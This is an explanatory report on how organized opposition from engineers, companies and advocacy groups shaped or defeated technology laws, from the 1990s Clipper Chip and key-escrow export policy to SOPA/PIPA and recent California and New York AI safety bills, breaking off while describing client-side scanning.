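# How organized opposition from technologists has killed or reshaped technology safety laws

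## What technologist opposition is and how it can stop a bill

Technologist opposition is organized resistance to a proposed law or government programme by engineers, researchers, technology companies, their investors and allied civil-society groups. It has been a regular part of American technology policy since at least 1993, when the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for police. Later targets include the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA), two copyright bills that failed in Congress in 2012, and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models.

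All of these proposals looked likely to succeed. The White House backed Clipper. Pew Research Center's *Social Media Win a Big One in Washington* (2012) reported that the two copyright bills had "significant support among Washington politicians and lobbyists". SB 1047 passed the California Senate 32 to 1, the Assembly 48 to 16, and the Senate again 30 to 9, according to a note by Bustamante in the legal bulletin IRIS, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Other laws have passed despite similar protests. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which made websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking, over the objections of digital-rights groups. The same year, Australia passed a law that lets agencies order companies to help them reach encrypted messages. Technologists objected in both groups of cases, so the presence of objections cannot explain why some proposals failed and others passed.

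### Who the opponents are

The word "technologists" covers four groups that often want different things. Independent engineers and researchers mostly offer technical judgement. Companies want to protect their products and limit their costs. Investors worry about firms that may not exist yet, and civil-society groups care about privacy, speech or open software.

The Clipper chip divided AT&T. The company agreed to build a telephone encryption device around the chip, and the government promised to buy a large number of them. But Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the system's encryption while defeating the government's access to it. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that some AT&T executives could not see why anyone would publish such a thing, while the laboratory's managers defended publication. The Electronic Frontier Foundation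 (EFF), a digital-rights group, did much of the campaigning against the chip. It collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments that industry and individuals sent the government on the proposed standard.

The coalition against SB 1047 was looser still. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* lists Google, Mozilla (the developer of the Firefox browser) and eight California Democrats in the US House among the critics. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said the organization favoured AI regulation but objected to wording that would shut out people who build on open-source software. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thanked Newsom for siding against "safetyism" and "doomerism". Surman and Andreessen probably could not have drafted a bill together, but to oppose this one they only had to agree that it should fail.

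Some technologists supported SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that backed the bill, had earlier gathered signatures from 350 AI researchers, executives and engineers for a warning that AI could threaten human existence. The eight House Democrats took up some of the opposing technologists' arguments, but they were politicians, which probably made them more useful to the campaign than technologists.

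### How a proposal can end

Opponents *kill* a proposal when its sponsors withdraw or abandon it, a chamber votes it down, or an executive vetoes it, and no weaker version passes at the same time. They *reshape* it when a law passes but its duties, penalties or scope change in response to their objections. They *delay* it when a vote or starting date is postponed. A law is *overridden* when another law displaces it, and a proposal passes *unchanged* when its main duties, scope and penalties survive.

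Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. In August 2024 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, amended it after advice from industry, removing a planned state Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. So opponents reshaped the bill first and killed it six weeks later. Congressional leaders announced only a delay for SOPA and PIPA. *Senate leader Reid postpones vote on anti-piracy bill* (Abrams, 2012) quotes the House committee chairman as putting his bill off "until there is wider agreement on a solution". The agreement never came, and both bills count as killed.

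A dead bill can also have a weaker successor. A year after the veto of SB 1047, California enacted SB 53, a *transparency law* that makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but doesn't require approval before release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, attributes several states' move from liability toward transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Counting SB 1047 as killed and SB 53 as reshaped keeps the governor's decisions on two different texts separate, though one could also reasonably treat the sequence as one long negotiation that ended in a reshaped law.

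Congress could override state AI laws through *federal preemption*, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same matter. A draft House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

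### Where a bill can die

A *veto point* is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal. A bill in Congress has to get through many of them, and its opponents need to win at only one. A committee chair can decline to schedule the bill, and so can the chamber's leaders once it leaves committee. In the Senate, a single member can place a hold, which is notice that the member will object to the quick procedures the chamber normally relies on. Senator Ron Wyden did this to PIPA as soon as it left committee, according to the ACLU's *The Internet Goes Dark*. Leaders can get past a hold with a cloture vote, which ends debate, but that takes 60 of the 100 senators. The same text must then pass the other chamber and go to the president, who can veto it. If the bill becomes law, a court can still strike it down.

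States work in much the same way, except that the governor holds the veto. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 1047 had that much support in its last Senate vote but received only 48 votes in the Assembly, so once it passed, its opponents had only the governor to persuade.

In New York, the governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the governor signs the original bill in exchange for "chapter amendments," a second bill that legislative leaders introduce with the changes the governor wants. The legislature approved the RAISE Act, a safety bill for large AI developers, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it, and reportedly threatened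 a veto unless the legislature replaced its whole text with California's law. The two sides settled in December. The final version dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and cut the top fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Hochul signed the amending bill on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

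Clipper was an executive programme that never went through a legislature. It was built on *key escrow*, a scheme in which a copy of each encryption key is stored so that the government can obtain it with legal authority. NIST, the federal standards agency, approved the standard even though nearly all comments from industry and individuals opposed it, according to its notice, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). But the same notice calls use of the devices "totally voluntary", so the standard depended on people choosing to adopt it. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip, and the government was the only major customer. Most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. NIST formally withdrew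 the standard in October 2015, after it had been defunct in practice for nearly two decades.

### The cases

| Year | Proposal | Main objection | Outcome | Safety law in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | Clipper Chip, a federal key escrow standard | Stored keys weaken everyone's security | Killed: approved, but hardly anyone adopted it | No |
| 2011–12 | SOPA and PIPA, on online piracy | Censorship of lawful websites | Killed: leaders shelved both | No |
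| 2016 | Burr–Feinstein draft, on court access to encrypted data | Companies would have to weaken their encryption | Killed: never formally introduced | No |
| 2018 | FOSTA, on websites and sex trafficking | Sites would remove lawful speech to avoid liability | Passed, core liability intact | No |
| 2018 | Australia's Assistance and Access Act | Orders to companies would weaken encryption | Passed, core powers intact | No |
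| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Liability would harm open models and innovation | Killed: governor's veto | Yes |
| 2025 | California's SB 53 | State rules would burden developers | Reshaped | Yes |
| 2025–26 | New York's RAISE Act | Broad duties, too little detail | Reshaped | Yes |
| 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | State rules would obstruct a national standard | Passed, with annual outside audits | Yes |
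| 2025–26 | Federal preemption of state AI laws | States would lose protections | Not enacted by early December 2026 | No |

A safety law in the strict sense puts duties on the makers of a technology to prevent serious harm to people or property. The four state AI bills fit this definition. SB 53, for example, defines the catastrophic risk it addresses as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The encryption proposals had a public-safety motive, but their aim was to give investigators access to data, and critics mainly objected that they would make the products less safe. SOPA and PIPA concerned copyright, and FOSTA concerned liability for what users post. Preemption is mainly a dispute over whether the federal government or the states may make the rules, although the Senate draft would also add safety duties.

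This report includes older cases because strict safety laws for software are recent and few, and many of the same organizations and arguments recur. The older cases are weaker evidence because a legislator who drops an AI safety bill risks being blamed for a disaster, while dropping SOPA risked annoying the film studios. That difference may make an AI safety bill harder to kill.

Most of the AI proposals apply to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. That group changes every few months (Sexton, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, 2026), but a law needs a test that developers can apply in advance. The usual test is a *compute threshold*, a minimum amount of calculation used in training. SB 53 sets it at more than 10^26 operations (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion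 operations a second, would need a little under four months to do that many.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, so legislators have adjusted the test. SB 1047 also required training to have cost more than $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 dropped the cost test and reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's compute threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and its officials may also designate a model based on its capabilities. Any fixed threshold covers more models over time. Sexton cites estimates that only a handful of models had passed 10^26 by mid-2025 and that 239 will have done so by 2030. Critics of SB 1047 also worried that a small, efficiently trained model could be dangerous yet fall below the threshold.

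An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. News reports often call such models "open source"; Meta's Llama is a well-known example. Surman objected that under SB 1047, a developer who had tested a model properly might still be liable if a stranger altered it and caused harm.

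### When opposition counts as decisive

Opposition counts as decisive only if the outcome would probably have been different without it. Loud opposition to a bill that failed does not show this. Better evidence would be a sudden change that follows the campaign and has no other obvious cause, or amendments that match what opponents had asked for. The timing is good evidence in the case of SOPA and PIPA. Publishers Weekly's *After Protest, Legislators Withdraw Support for SOPA, PIPA* reported that at least seven senators who had co-sponsored PIPA abandoned it around the time of the protest. Even so, three rival explanations need checking in every case.

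One is the *status quo advantage*, which defenders of existing law have because most bills fail anyway. By MultiState's count, state legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted over 100 laws, so roughly one in ten succeeded that year (some of the rest carried over into 2026). A lobby that opposed AI bills at random would have appeared to win about nine times in ten. This advantage matters much less for SB 1047, which had already passed both chambers, because governors sign most bills that reach them.

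The decision-maker may also have had reasons of their own. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, noted near the start that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor with that much of an industry in the state might have vetoed the bill without any campaign. The House Democrats had warned Newsom about the state's economy six weeks earlier, but the veto is equally consistent with their having persuaded him and with his having already agreed. The message gives the reasons he chose to publish, which may not be the ones that decided the veto.

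Finally, a proposal may have had defects that would have made it fail even without opposition. Blaze, who had more reason than most to claim credit for Clipper's failure, thinks key escrow would probably have failed even if the chip had worked as designed. The stored keys were too attractive a target for thieves, and the scheme required costly hardware when software could encrypt almost for free. This explanation is the hardest to separate from opposition, because opponents are often the people who find the defects. One test is whether the defect would have mattered if nobody had pointed it out. Clipper's price would have deterred buyers without any help from critics, whereas a badly chosen compute threshold does not stop a governor from signing a bill unless someone argues against it.

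## The Clipper Chip: the security argument and the market argument

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. It used DES, the government's published encryption standard, and the police would have had no practical way to listen in. According to Blaze, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper Chip, that left a way in for wiretaps. Officials persuaded AT&T to switch to it, and the company recalled the DES models.

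In a directive of April 16, 1993, President Clinton told the Attorney General to buy encryption devices for the government's own use and to ask manufacturers to install the chip (White House, *Public Encryption Management*, 1993). Adoption was voluntary, but export controls gave the government leverage over companies that wanted to sell abroad. American law treated encryption as a munition. Companies could sell any encryption at home, but they needed a licence to export it, and the government rarely granted one for strong encryption. Clipper offered them strong encryption that they could also export.

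### How the chip worked

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, which is a long number, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys. DES had 56-bit keys. Clipper used Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed, with 80-bit keys, so an attacker trying every key would face nearly 17 million times as many. The government invited a panel of outside experts to examine Skipjack. According to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, the panel estimated that 36 years would pass before breaking Skipjack this way cost as little as breaking DES did then. (The arithmetic works if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, since Skipjack has 24 more bits.)

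So the police were not relying on a weak cipher. They were relying on a copy of the key. Two Clipper telephones agreed on a fresh *session key* for each call, and each chip then sent the other a block of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. The chip built the LEAF in three steps:

1. It encrypted the 80-bit session key with its *unit key*, a number unique to that chip.
2. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number that lets the receiving chip test whether the LEAF is valid.
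3. It encrypted the whole block with a *family key* that all Clipper chips shared.

Two federal agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury, each held one share of every unit key. The key had a 1 wherever the binary digits of the two shares differed and a 0 wherever they matched, so shares of 1011 and 0110 would give the key 1101. A thief who stole only the first share could not rule out any of the sixteen possible four-digit keys, so one corrupt agency could not work out a key alone.

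To listen to a call, the police first needed legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order. They recorded the call, opened the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number. Then they took the serial number and the order to both agencies and combined the two shares into the unit key. They used the unit key to recover the session key, which decrypted the call. The same unit key would let them decrypt any other call they had recorded from that device.

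### What Matt Blaze found

This was useful to the police only if people could not use Skipjack without sending a genuine LEAF. The receiving chip therefore did not decrypt anything until it had checked the LEAF. But it had no copy of the sender's unit key, so it could verify only the checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside was real.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, tested this on a prototype computer card from the NSA that contained a more elaborate version of the chip. A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A cheat could feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real LEAF. At about 38 milliseconds per attempt, this would take 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes. The recipient's chip would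 accept the forgery, but police who decrypted it would find a meaningless serial number and key.

A 42-minute search is too slow for telephone calls, Clipper's main purpose, but practical for email and stored files. Blaze wrote a file-encryption program that ran the search in the background. He calculated that sixty cards sharing the work would finish it in less than 45 seconds.

The flaw defeated the wiretap but did not expose anybody's messages, and Blaze pointed out that in a sense it made users safer, because it removed a possible line of attack. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, emphasized this point. NIST added that government researchers had always known that a determined user could get round the access feature, and that anyone who wanted to would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow. This was an odd defence, because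 it conceded one of the critics' main points. Senator Patrick Leahy had asked that year why any sophisticated criminal would use the one code to which the government held the keys.

Blaze also suggested repairs. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the average search on one card to about five years, and he showed how to fit one into the existing 128 bits, which would have added a few seconds' work for the police. Kehl and colleagues, who work at a pro-encryption policy institute, call his discovery the "final death blow" for the chip. The discovery embarrassed the government on the front page of the *New York Times*, but a repairable flaw that mostly affected email seems too small to have ended a telephone programme by itself. The government also kept pursuing key escrow for at least three more years.

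### From Clipper to "key recovery"

Opposition had formed long before Blaze's paper. In May 1993, 26 large computer companies criticized the economics of the plan through their trade association, including AT&T, even though it was building the only Clipper telephone. In January 1994, more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates complained to Clinton that agencies concerned with surveillance had developed the plan in secret, in a letter organized by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR 1994).

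The letter grew into an internet petition. CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) counted more than 47,000 signatures by April 29 and called the petition the largest electronic one to date. The press release also cited a Time/CNN poll in which 80% of Americans opposed Clipper. This opposition had no obvious effect on the standard, which the administration had approved on February 4, eleven days after the experts' letter, and did not withdraw when the petition arrived. In April 1993 officials had left open whether they would restrict other encryption if the voluntary scheme failed, but the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) tried to reassure critics by promising not to restrict encryption within the United States. It also allowed exports of Clipper products to most countries.

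That summer the administration began to look for something companies would accept. On July 21 EFF put out a notice headed "White House retreats on Clipper", which Weaver (1994) forwarded to a programmers' mailing list in *Clipper news*. The administration had backed away from the chip but kept the idea of escrow. Under the next versions, companies could use software instead of special hardware, and government-certified private firms would hold the keys. By 1996 officials were calling this "key recovery" and promoting it as a convenience for people who lost their keys. Opponents called the new versions Clipper II and Clipper III.

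In October 1996, when the export limit was a 40-bit key, Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build key recovery into later products. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. Licences lasted six months, and a company that showed no progress could lose its licence. After the two years, exports above 40 bits would need key recovery.

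Many companies took the offer. Eleven of them, including Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and the encryption company RSA, formed a "key-recovery alliance" that month, and it grew to more than fifty. A spokeswoman for Gore said the administration now had a critical mass of companies willing to cooperate. It is hard to know how many of them intended to follow through, since they got the better export terms immediately and had to deliver the recovery feature only later. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA's data security business, joined the alliance but wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. In an interview with Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, he said some members had genuinely wanted to help and others just hadn't wanted to say no.

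### The security argument

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, Blaze among them, published the fullest technical case against these schemes. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, did not attack a particular design. They argued that the trouble came from what the police were asking for, whoever held the keys:

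1. The police want to read encrypted messages quickly, at any hour, and without the user's knowledge. American rules at the time gave key holders two hours to answer a request.
2. To make that possible, somebody other than the user has to keep secret keys for a long time.
3. Thieves can steal those keys, insiders can sell them, and a hurried clerk can hand them to someone with a forged court order.
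4. Without escrow this risk need not exist. Two telephones can create a key for one call and destroy it when the call ends, after which nobody can decrypt a recording.
5. So a system with government access is less secure than the same system without it.

The conclusion is hard to dispute, because adding another way into a system gives attackers one more thing to try. To estimate how much security people would lose, the authors relied on their judgement about scale. They counted more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States that might request keys and over 800 encryption products worldwide, and expected hundreds of billions of session keys. Nobody had run a secure system of that size, so they could not measure its cost, but they thought it might be many billions of dollars. Their best evidence was Clipper. If the NSA, perhaps the most advanced cryptographic organization in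 the world, had released an escrow system with flaws, others would probably do worse.

To reduce the risk of theft, the government's plan was to split each key between two agencies. Abelson and colleagues accepted that splitting could reduce the risk, but argued that it would at least double the key holders' costs and that the police would still have to reassemble the whole key somewhere, in a hurry. They also rejected the claim that customers wanted key recovery for themselves. A company may well want a spare key to its stored files, but it has no use for a spare key to a telephone call, because if the key fails, the callers can just set up a new one.

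A more serious objection is that key escrow could make systems less secure and still be worth adopting. The authors knew this and declined to endorse or condemn any proposal. Their conclusion justifies rejecting key escrow only if the added risk outweighs the benefit of solving or preventing crimes with wiretaps. Jarvis and Martin suggest that officials saw it this way. Officials may have accepted that escrow created a weakness and still thought it worthwhile. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency had been right to expect criminals and terrorists to exploit strong encryption.

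For years there was little sign of the damage Baker feared. In 2011, Blaze cited the latest federal count of wiretaps, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and obtained the evidence in all six. Those numbers predate phones that encrypt their contents by default, so they are better evidence about the 1990s forecasts than about later disputes.

Some of the authors worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, including Microsoft, Sun and AT&T. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which coordinated the study, received industry funding, according to Jarvis and Martin. These ties matter little for the five steps, which any reader can check, but they are a reason for some caution about the cost estimates.

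### The market argument

The companies' own argument required no cryptography:

1. Foreign customers want strong encryption and can buy it from suppliers outside the United States.
2. They will refuse products to which the American government can get the keys.
3. So escrow would cost American companies foreign sales, just as the internet was opening up those markets.
4. Strong encryption would spread anyway, through foreign products that American intelligence agencies understood less well.

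There was decent evidence that foreign suppliers existed. In 1993 the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, although it described only 15 as mass-market software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and judged the products comparable in quality to American ones. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that many business customers would not buy software without encryption.

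The second premise had much less evidence to support it. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years from export controls, which kept strong American products off foreign markets altogether. It did not estimate what would happen if companies could sell strong products with escrow. Foreign governments provided some support for the premise in 1997, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow and the European Commission rejected it as a threat to online commerce. But France had sided with the United States, and a government's position is only indirect evidence of what its companies would buy.

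Baker told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim. He thought escrow might have sold abroad with some adjustments. A product sold in Turkey, for instance, could have had its keys stored there, under the control of Turkish courts. No one in industry wanted to work on that, and the NSA could hardly contradict the companies about their own customers.

John Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF, sees the foreign governments as the problem. In *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow* (2025), he argues that no company could give one government access without giving it to all of them, including those that already spy on a large scale. Baker's arrangement might have eased a Turkish buyer's fear of the US government, but an American bank with an office in Istanbul would then have had to worry about the Turkish government. The arrangement would also have created more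 stores of keys, each with the risks that Abelson and colleagues described. The market argument therefore drew on the security argument. Customers had more reason to avoid escrowed products if escrow made those products less secure, though nobody tested how many customers cared.

Jim Dempsey, who worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that, true or not, the claim became "an almost immovable object". Officials could answer privacy worries by pointing to warrants and split keys, but they had no sales figures of their own to counter it. The fourth premise also matched their own concerns. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he would rather they bought an American product than an Israeli or Russian one that the government knew nothing about.

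### The courts, Congress and the end of export controls

Three men challenged the export rules in court on free-speech grounds. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked in 1994 to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included source code for encryption programs. The State Department let him export the printed book but classified a disk containing the same code as a munition. A judge in Washington dismissed his case in March 1996, calling the matter a "political question".

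Daniel Bernstein, who had written a short program that turned a legally exportable mathematical function into an encryption tool, was more successful with the lawsuit that EFF sponsored in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel in California ruled in April 1996 that source code counts as speech, and later that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. Clinton moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department that November, but Patel ruled against the new rules too. The government then got her ruling put on hold while it appealed. The third challenger, law professor Peter Junger, sued in August 1996 for the right to teach encryption software to classes that included foreign students. Kehl and colleagues note that two of the three cases ended only much later, with mixed rulings.

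Congress was just as divided, and it had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for a study. The council's 1996 report, which ran to more than 700 pages, recommended that no law ban any form of encryption within the United States and that the government loosen export controls gradually without abolishing them. It also found that people could debate the policy sensibly without classified information, which weakened officials' appeals to secrets they could not share.

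Members of Congress introduced bills on both sides. The Anti-Electronic Racketeering Act of 1995 favoured escrow. Senator Conrad Burns's Pro-CODE bill of 1996 would have prohibited mandatory escrow, and Representative Bob Goodlatte's SAFE bill would also have removed most export limits. None of these bills became law, even though SAFE eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. Congress did pass a wiretap law, CALEA, in 1994, but it left people free to encrypt their own calls. Dempsey remembers a large group in the middle who did not follow the issue closely or claim to understand it.

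The administration therefore ended most of the controls itself. In September 1998 it allowed exports of 56-bit products without a licence and stopped asking companies for key-recovery plans. A year later it announced that it would lift nearly all restrictions on retail encryption of any key length. The new rules, issued in January 2000, kept limits on sales to countries under sanctions and to foreign governments.

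### Why the government gave up

The government never announced a specific end date for key escrow, and people who were there disagree about what ended it. Jarvis and Martin place the end around late 1997. Between October 2020 and March 2021 they asked 55 people, including former officials, executives, campaigners and academics, for interviews about it. About 30% replied and just over 20% agreed to take part. The researchers asked every participant the same questions by video, and they name eleven interviewees.

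They took four possible causes from the existing literature: the spread of cryptographic knowledge among the public, the court cases, the conflict in Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign markets. They concluded that industry's market argument was most likely decisive and that the other three contributed much less. The interviewees who gave, or nearly gave, a view on what mattered most said the following.

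| Interviewee | Role in the 1990s | What they credited |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce McConnell | Co-chaired the administration's encryption committee | Industry, as the biggest factor |
| Dorothy Denning | Academic, FBI adviser and Clipper supporter | Industry, perhaps above all else |
| William Reinsch | Commerce Department | No single cause, but industry resistance was important |
| Stewart Baker | NSA general counsel until 1994 | Industry together with privacy groups |
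| Jim Bidzos | RSA | Industry lobbyists |
| Mitch Kapor | EFF co-founder | The unstoppable spread of encryption |
| Marc Rotenberg | Privacy campaigner | The courts, the OECD and the National Research Council, among others |
| Richard George | NSA technical director | Court rulings and public anger over privacy |

Interviewees gave public cryptography little weight as a cause. The best-known free encryption program, Phil Zimmermann's PGP, was so hard to use that few people did. McConnell called it "background noise" in policy discussions, and Denning thought it had no effect. Interviewees also gave Congress little weight. This is a little surprising, since a 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued that the White House backed down because Congress would otherwise have passed SAFE. The bill had 258 sponsors and could have put pressure on the president even without passing.

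George was the main dissenter. He told Jarvis and Martin that the court rulings had brought the policy "to its knees", that the country was "up in arms" about privacy, and that he had not seen industry as a big influence. Jarvis and Martin doubt that he could see much of industry's lobbying from his post inside the NSA. That is fair, but Baker's view was also limited, since he had left the agency by 1994, about three years before the policy ended. McConnell was better placed than either of them. He recalls that the policy papers sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned the court cases as important. Historians could check this against the archives, which makes it better evidence than anyone's general impression of what mattered most.

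The timing also counts against George's explanation. By the end of 1997, Karn had lost in the trial court and Bernstein's victory was on hold. Public hostility was already intense in 1994, but the policy lasted for years afterward. The courts may still have influenced the later decision to free exports, which Gilmore links to the government's defeat in the Bernstein appeal.

All of this evidence comes from a small group of people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier. Nearly four-fifths of those approached did not take part. The named interviewees include Denning, who advised the FBI, but no FBI officials and nobody from Microsoft, which led much of the lobbying. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that former officials may be unable to discuss classified matters and that people on every side may want to protect their reputations. For example, Bidzos recalls Clinton telling him at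 a fundraiser that industry had the better argument. Clinton may have said this, but he may only have been being polite, and Bidzos had an interest in remembering it.

Blaze (2008), in *Rewriting the cryptography debate*, instead attributes Clipper's failure to its technical problems and cost. Jarvis and Martin reply that Blaze's own discovery came in 1994, too early to explain the end of a policy that was still in place in 1997, and that no interviewee called it decisive. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Blaze is explaining why the chip failed, and its price would have put buyers off anyway, while Jarvis and Martin are explaining why the government gave up on escrow in any form.

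Opposition was probably decisive for the wider policy, though the interviews can't prove it. The software versions removed the cost of special hardware, and more than fifty companies had at least nominally agreed to cooperate. But the administration had chosen a voluntary scheme, so it needed those companies to build the products and sell them abroad. Reinsch said everybody understood that it would not work "if the companies didn't want to make it work".

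## Encryption proposals since 2014: defeats that had to be repeated

The American government's retreat from key escrow held for well over a decade. Then in September 2014 Apple released iPhone software that encrypted a phone's contents under the owner's passcode, so Apple could no longer unlock phones for the police. Within weeks, FBI director James Comey publicly called for a change in the law. Governments on three continents have since sought access to encrypted data, and several tried again after losing.

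A defeat is *durable* if supporters give up afterward, or cannot get the proposal's central power back into a serious proposal for many years. Clipper's defeat was fairly durable by that standard, but most later ones were not. Website blocking, the main remedy in SOPA, has also returned to Congress.

### The security argument in 2015

Many of the cryptographers who had criticized key recovery in 1997 came back to the subject when Comey did. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, examined "exceptional access", meaning any arrangement that lets the police read data the system would otherwise keep from them. They reached the same conclusion as in 1997, but several of the premises were new, because engineers had changed the way they built encryption:

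1. Good messaging apps now delete each key after use, a practice called *forward secrecy*, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages.
2. The obvious way to give the police access is to encrypt each message key a second time, under a key that an escrow agent keeps. Anyone who steals the agent's key can then read every message it ever covered, which undoes forward secrecy.
3. Apps also use *authenticated encryption*, in which one key both hides a message and proves that nobody altered it. An outsider who holds that key can forge messages as well as read them.
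4. Access features add complexity, and complex software has more flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test these features, and the police would use them secretly, which makes testing harder.
5. As in 1997, stored keys would attract thieves, and the police want data too quickly for engineers to keep the keys offline or split them up.
6. Nobody has a rule for deciding which governments get access. If Britain can demand it from an American company, so can China.

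The authors concluded that legislators should reject exceptional access unless its supporters produce a concrete design that outside experts can examine.

They also had better evidence than in 1997, when they relied mostly on their own judgement. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping feature of a Vodafone telephone switch in Greece to listen to about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. The NSA once tested telephone switches built to meet wiretapping rules and found security problems in all of them. These findings strongly support the fourth premise, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such break-ins would happen with phones and messaging apps, or of whether the harm would exceed the benefit to investigators.

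### What the police and child-protection bodies reply

Comey said that he wanted a "front door" with clear legal rules, and that companies should design access in from the start instead of improvising it when police ask for it. Careful design would reduce the number of flaws, so this partly answers the fourth premise. It doesn't address the second, because somebody would still have to keep even a carefully designed escrow key for years.

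A better reply is that companies already keep keys like this. Many employers hold spare keys to their staff's laptops. Apple keeps the keys to iCloud accounts unless the customer turns on Advanced Data Protection, which stores them only on the customer's devices. If Apple can guard those keys, the police may reasonably ask why it could not guard others. Abelson and colleagues answer that a scheme that works inside one company would be far harder to run for thousands of police agencies in many countries. That argument is convincing against a universal system but less so against a rule that only requires Apple to keep the keys it already holds. The dispute over such a rule is about how much extra risk customers should have to accept.

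Child-protection bodies have a different complaint. A wiretap starts with a suspect, but many child-abuse investigations start when a company scans its own servers and finds an illegal picture. In 2020 Facebook made about 20 million of the 21.7 million reports received by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse. Under end-to-end encryption only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot scan it. Levy and Robinson, technical directors at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its parent intelligence agency, GCHQ, wrote in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that such encryption "breaks many of the mitigations in place today". They also thought the debate had focused too much on known pictures, when online abuse takes many other forms.

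The number of reports overstates the number of children involved. Facebook said that over 90% of the abuse material it reported in two months of 2020 was the same as, or looked like, material it had reported before. Even so, none of the six premises includes an estimate of how many abusers would go undetected, and pointing this out is probably the supporters' best argument.

In 2018, Levy and Robinson had also offered something close to a concrete design. A messaging company would silently add a police officer to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. This avoided the need for anyone to store a master key, but it created a new security problem. Critics replied that the company would have to make the app show a false list of participants, and that users could then never trust the list.

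### Scanning before encryption

*Client-side scanning* moves the search from the company's servers to the user's own phone. In the simplest version:

1. A clearinghouse such as NCMEC turns each known abuse picture into a *perceptual hash*, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format.
2. The phone computes the fingerprint of each picture the user is about to send.
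3. Software compares it with the clearinghouse's list.
4. If there is a match, the company or the authorities receive a report. Otherwise the app encrypts the picture and sends it as usual.

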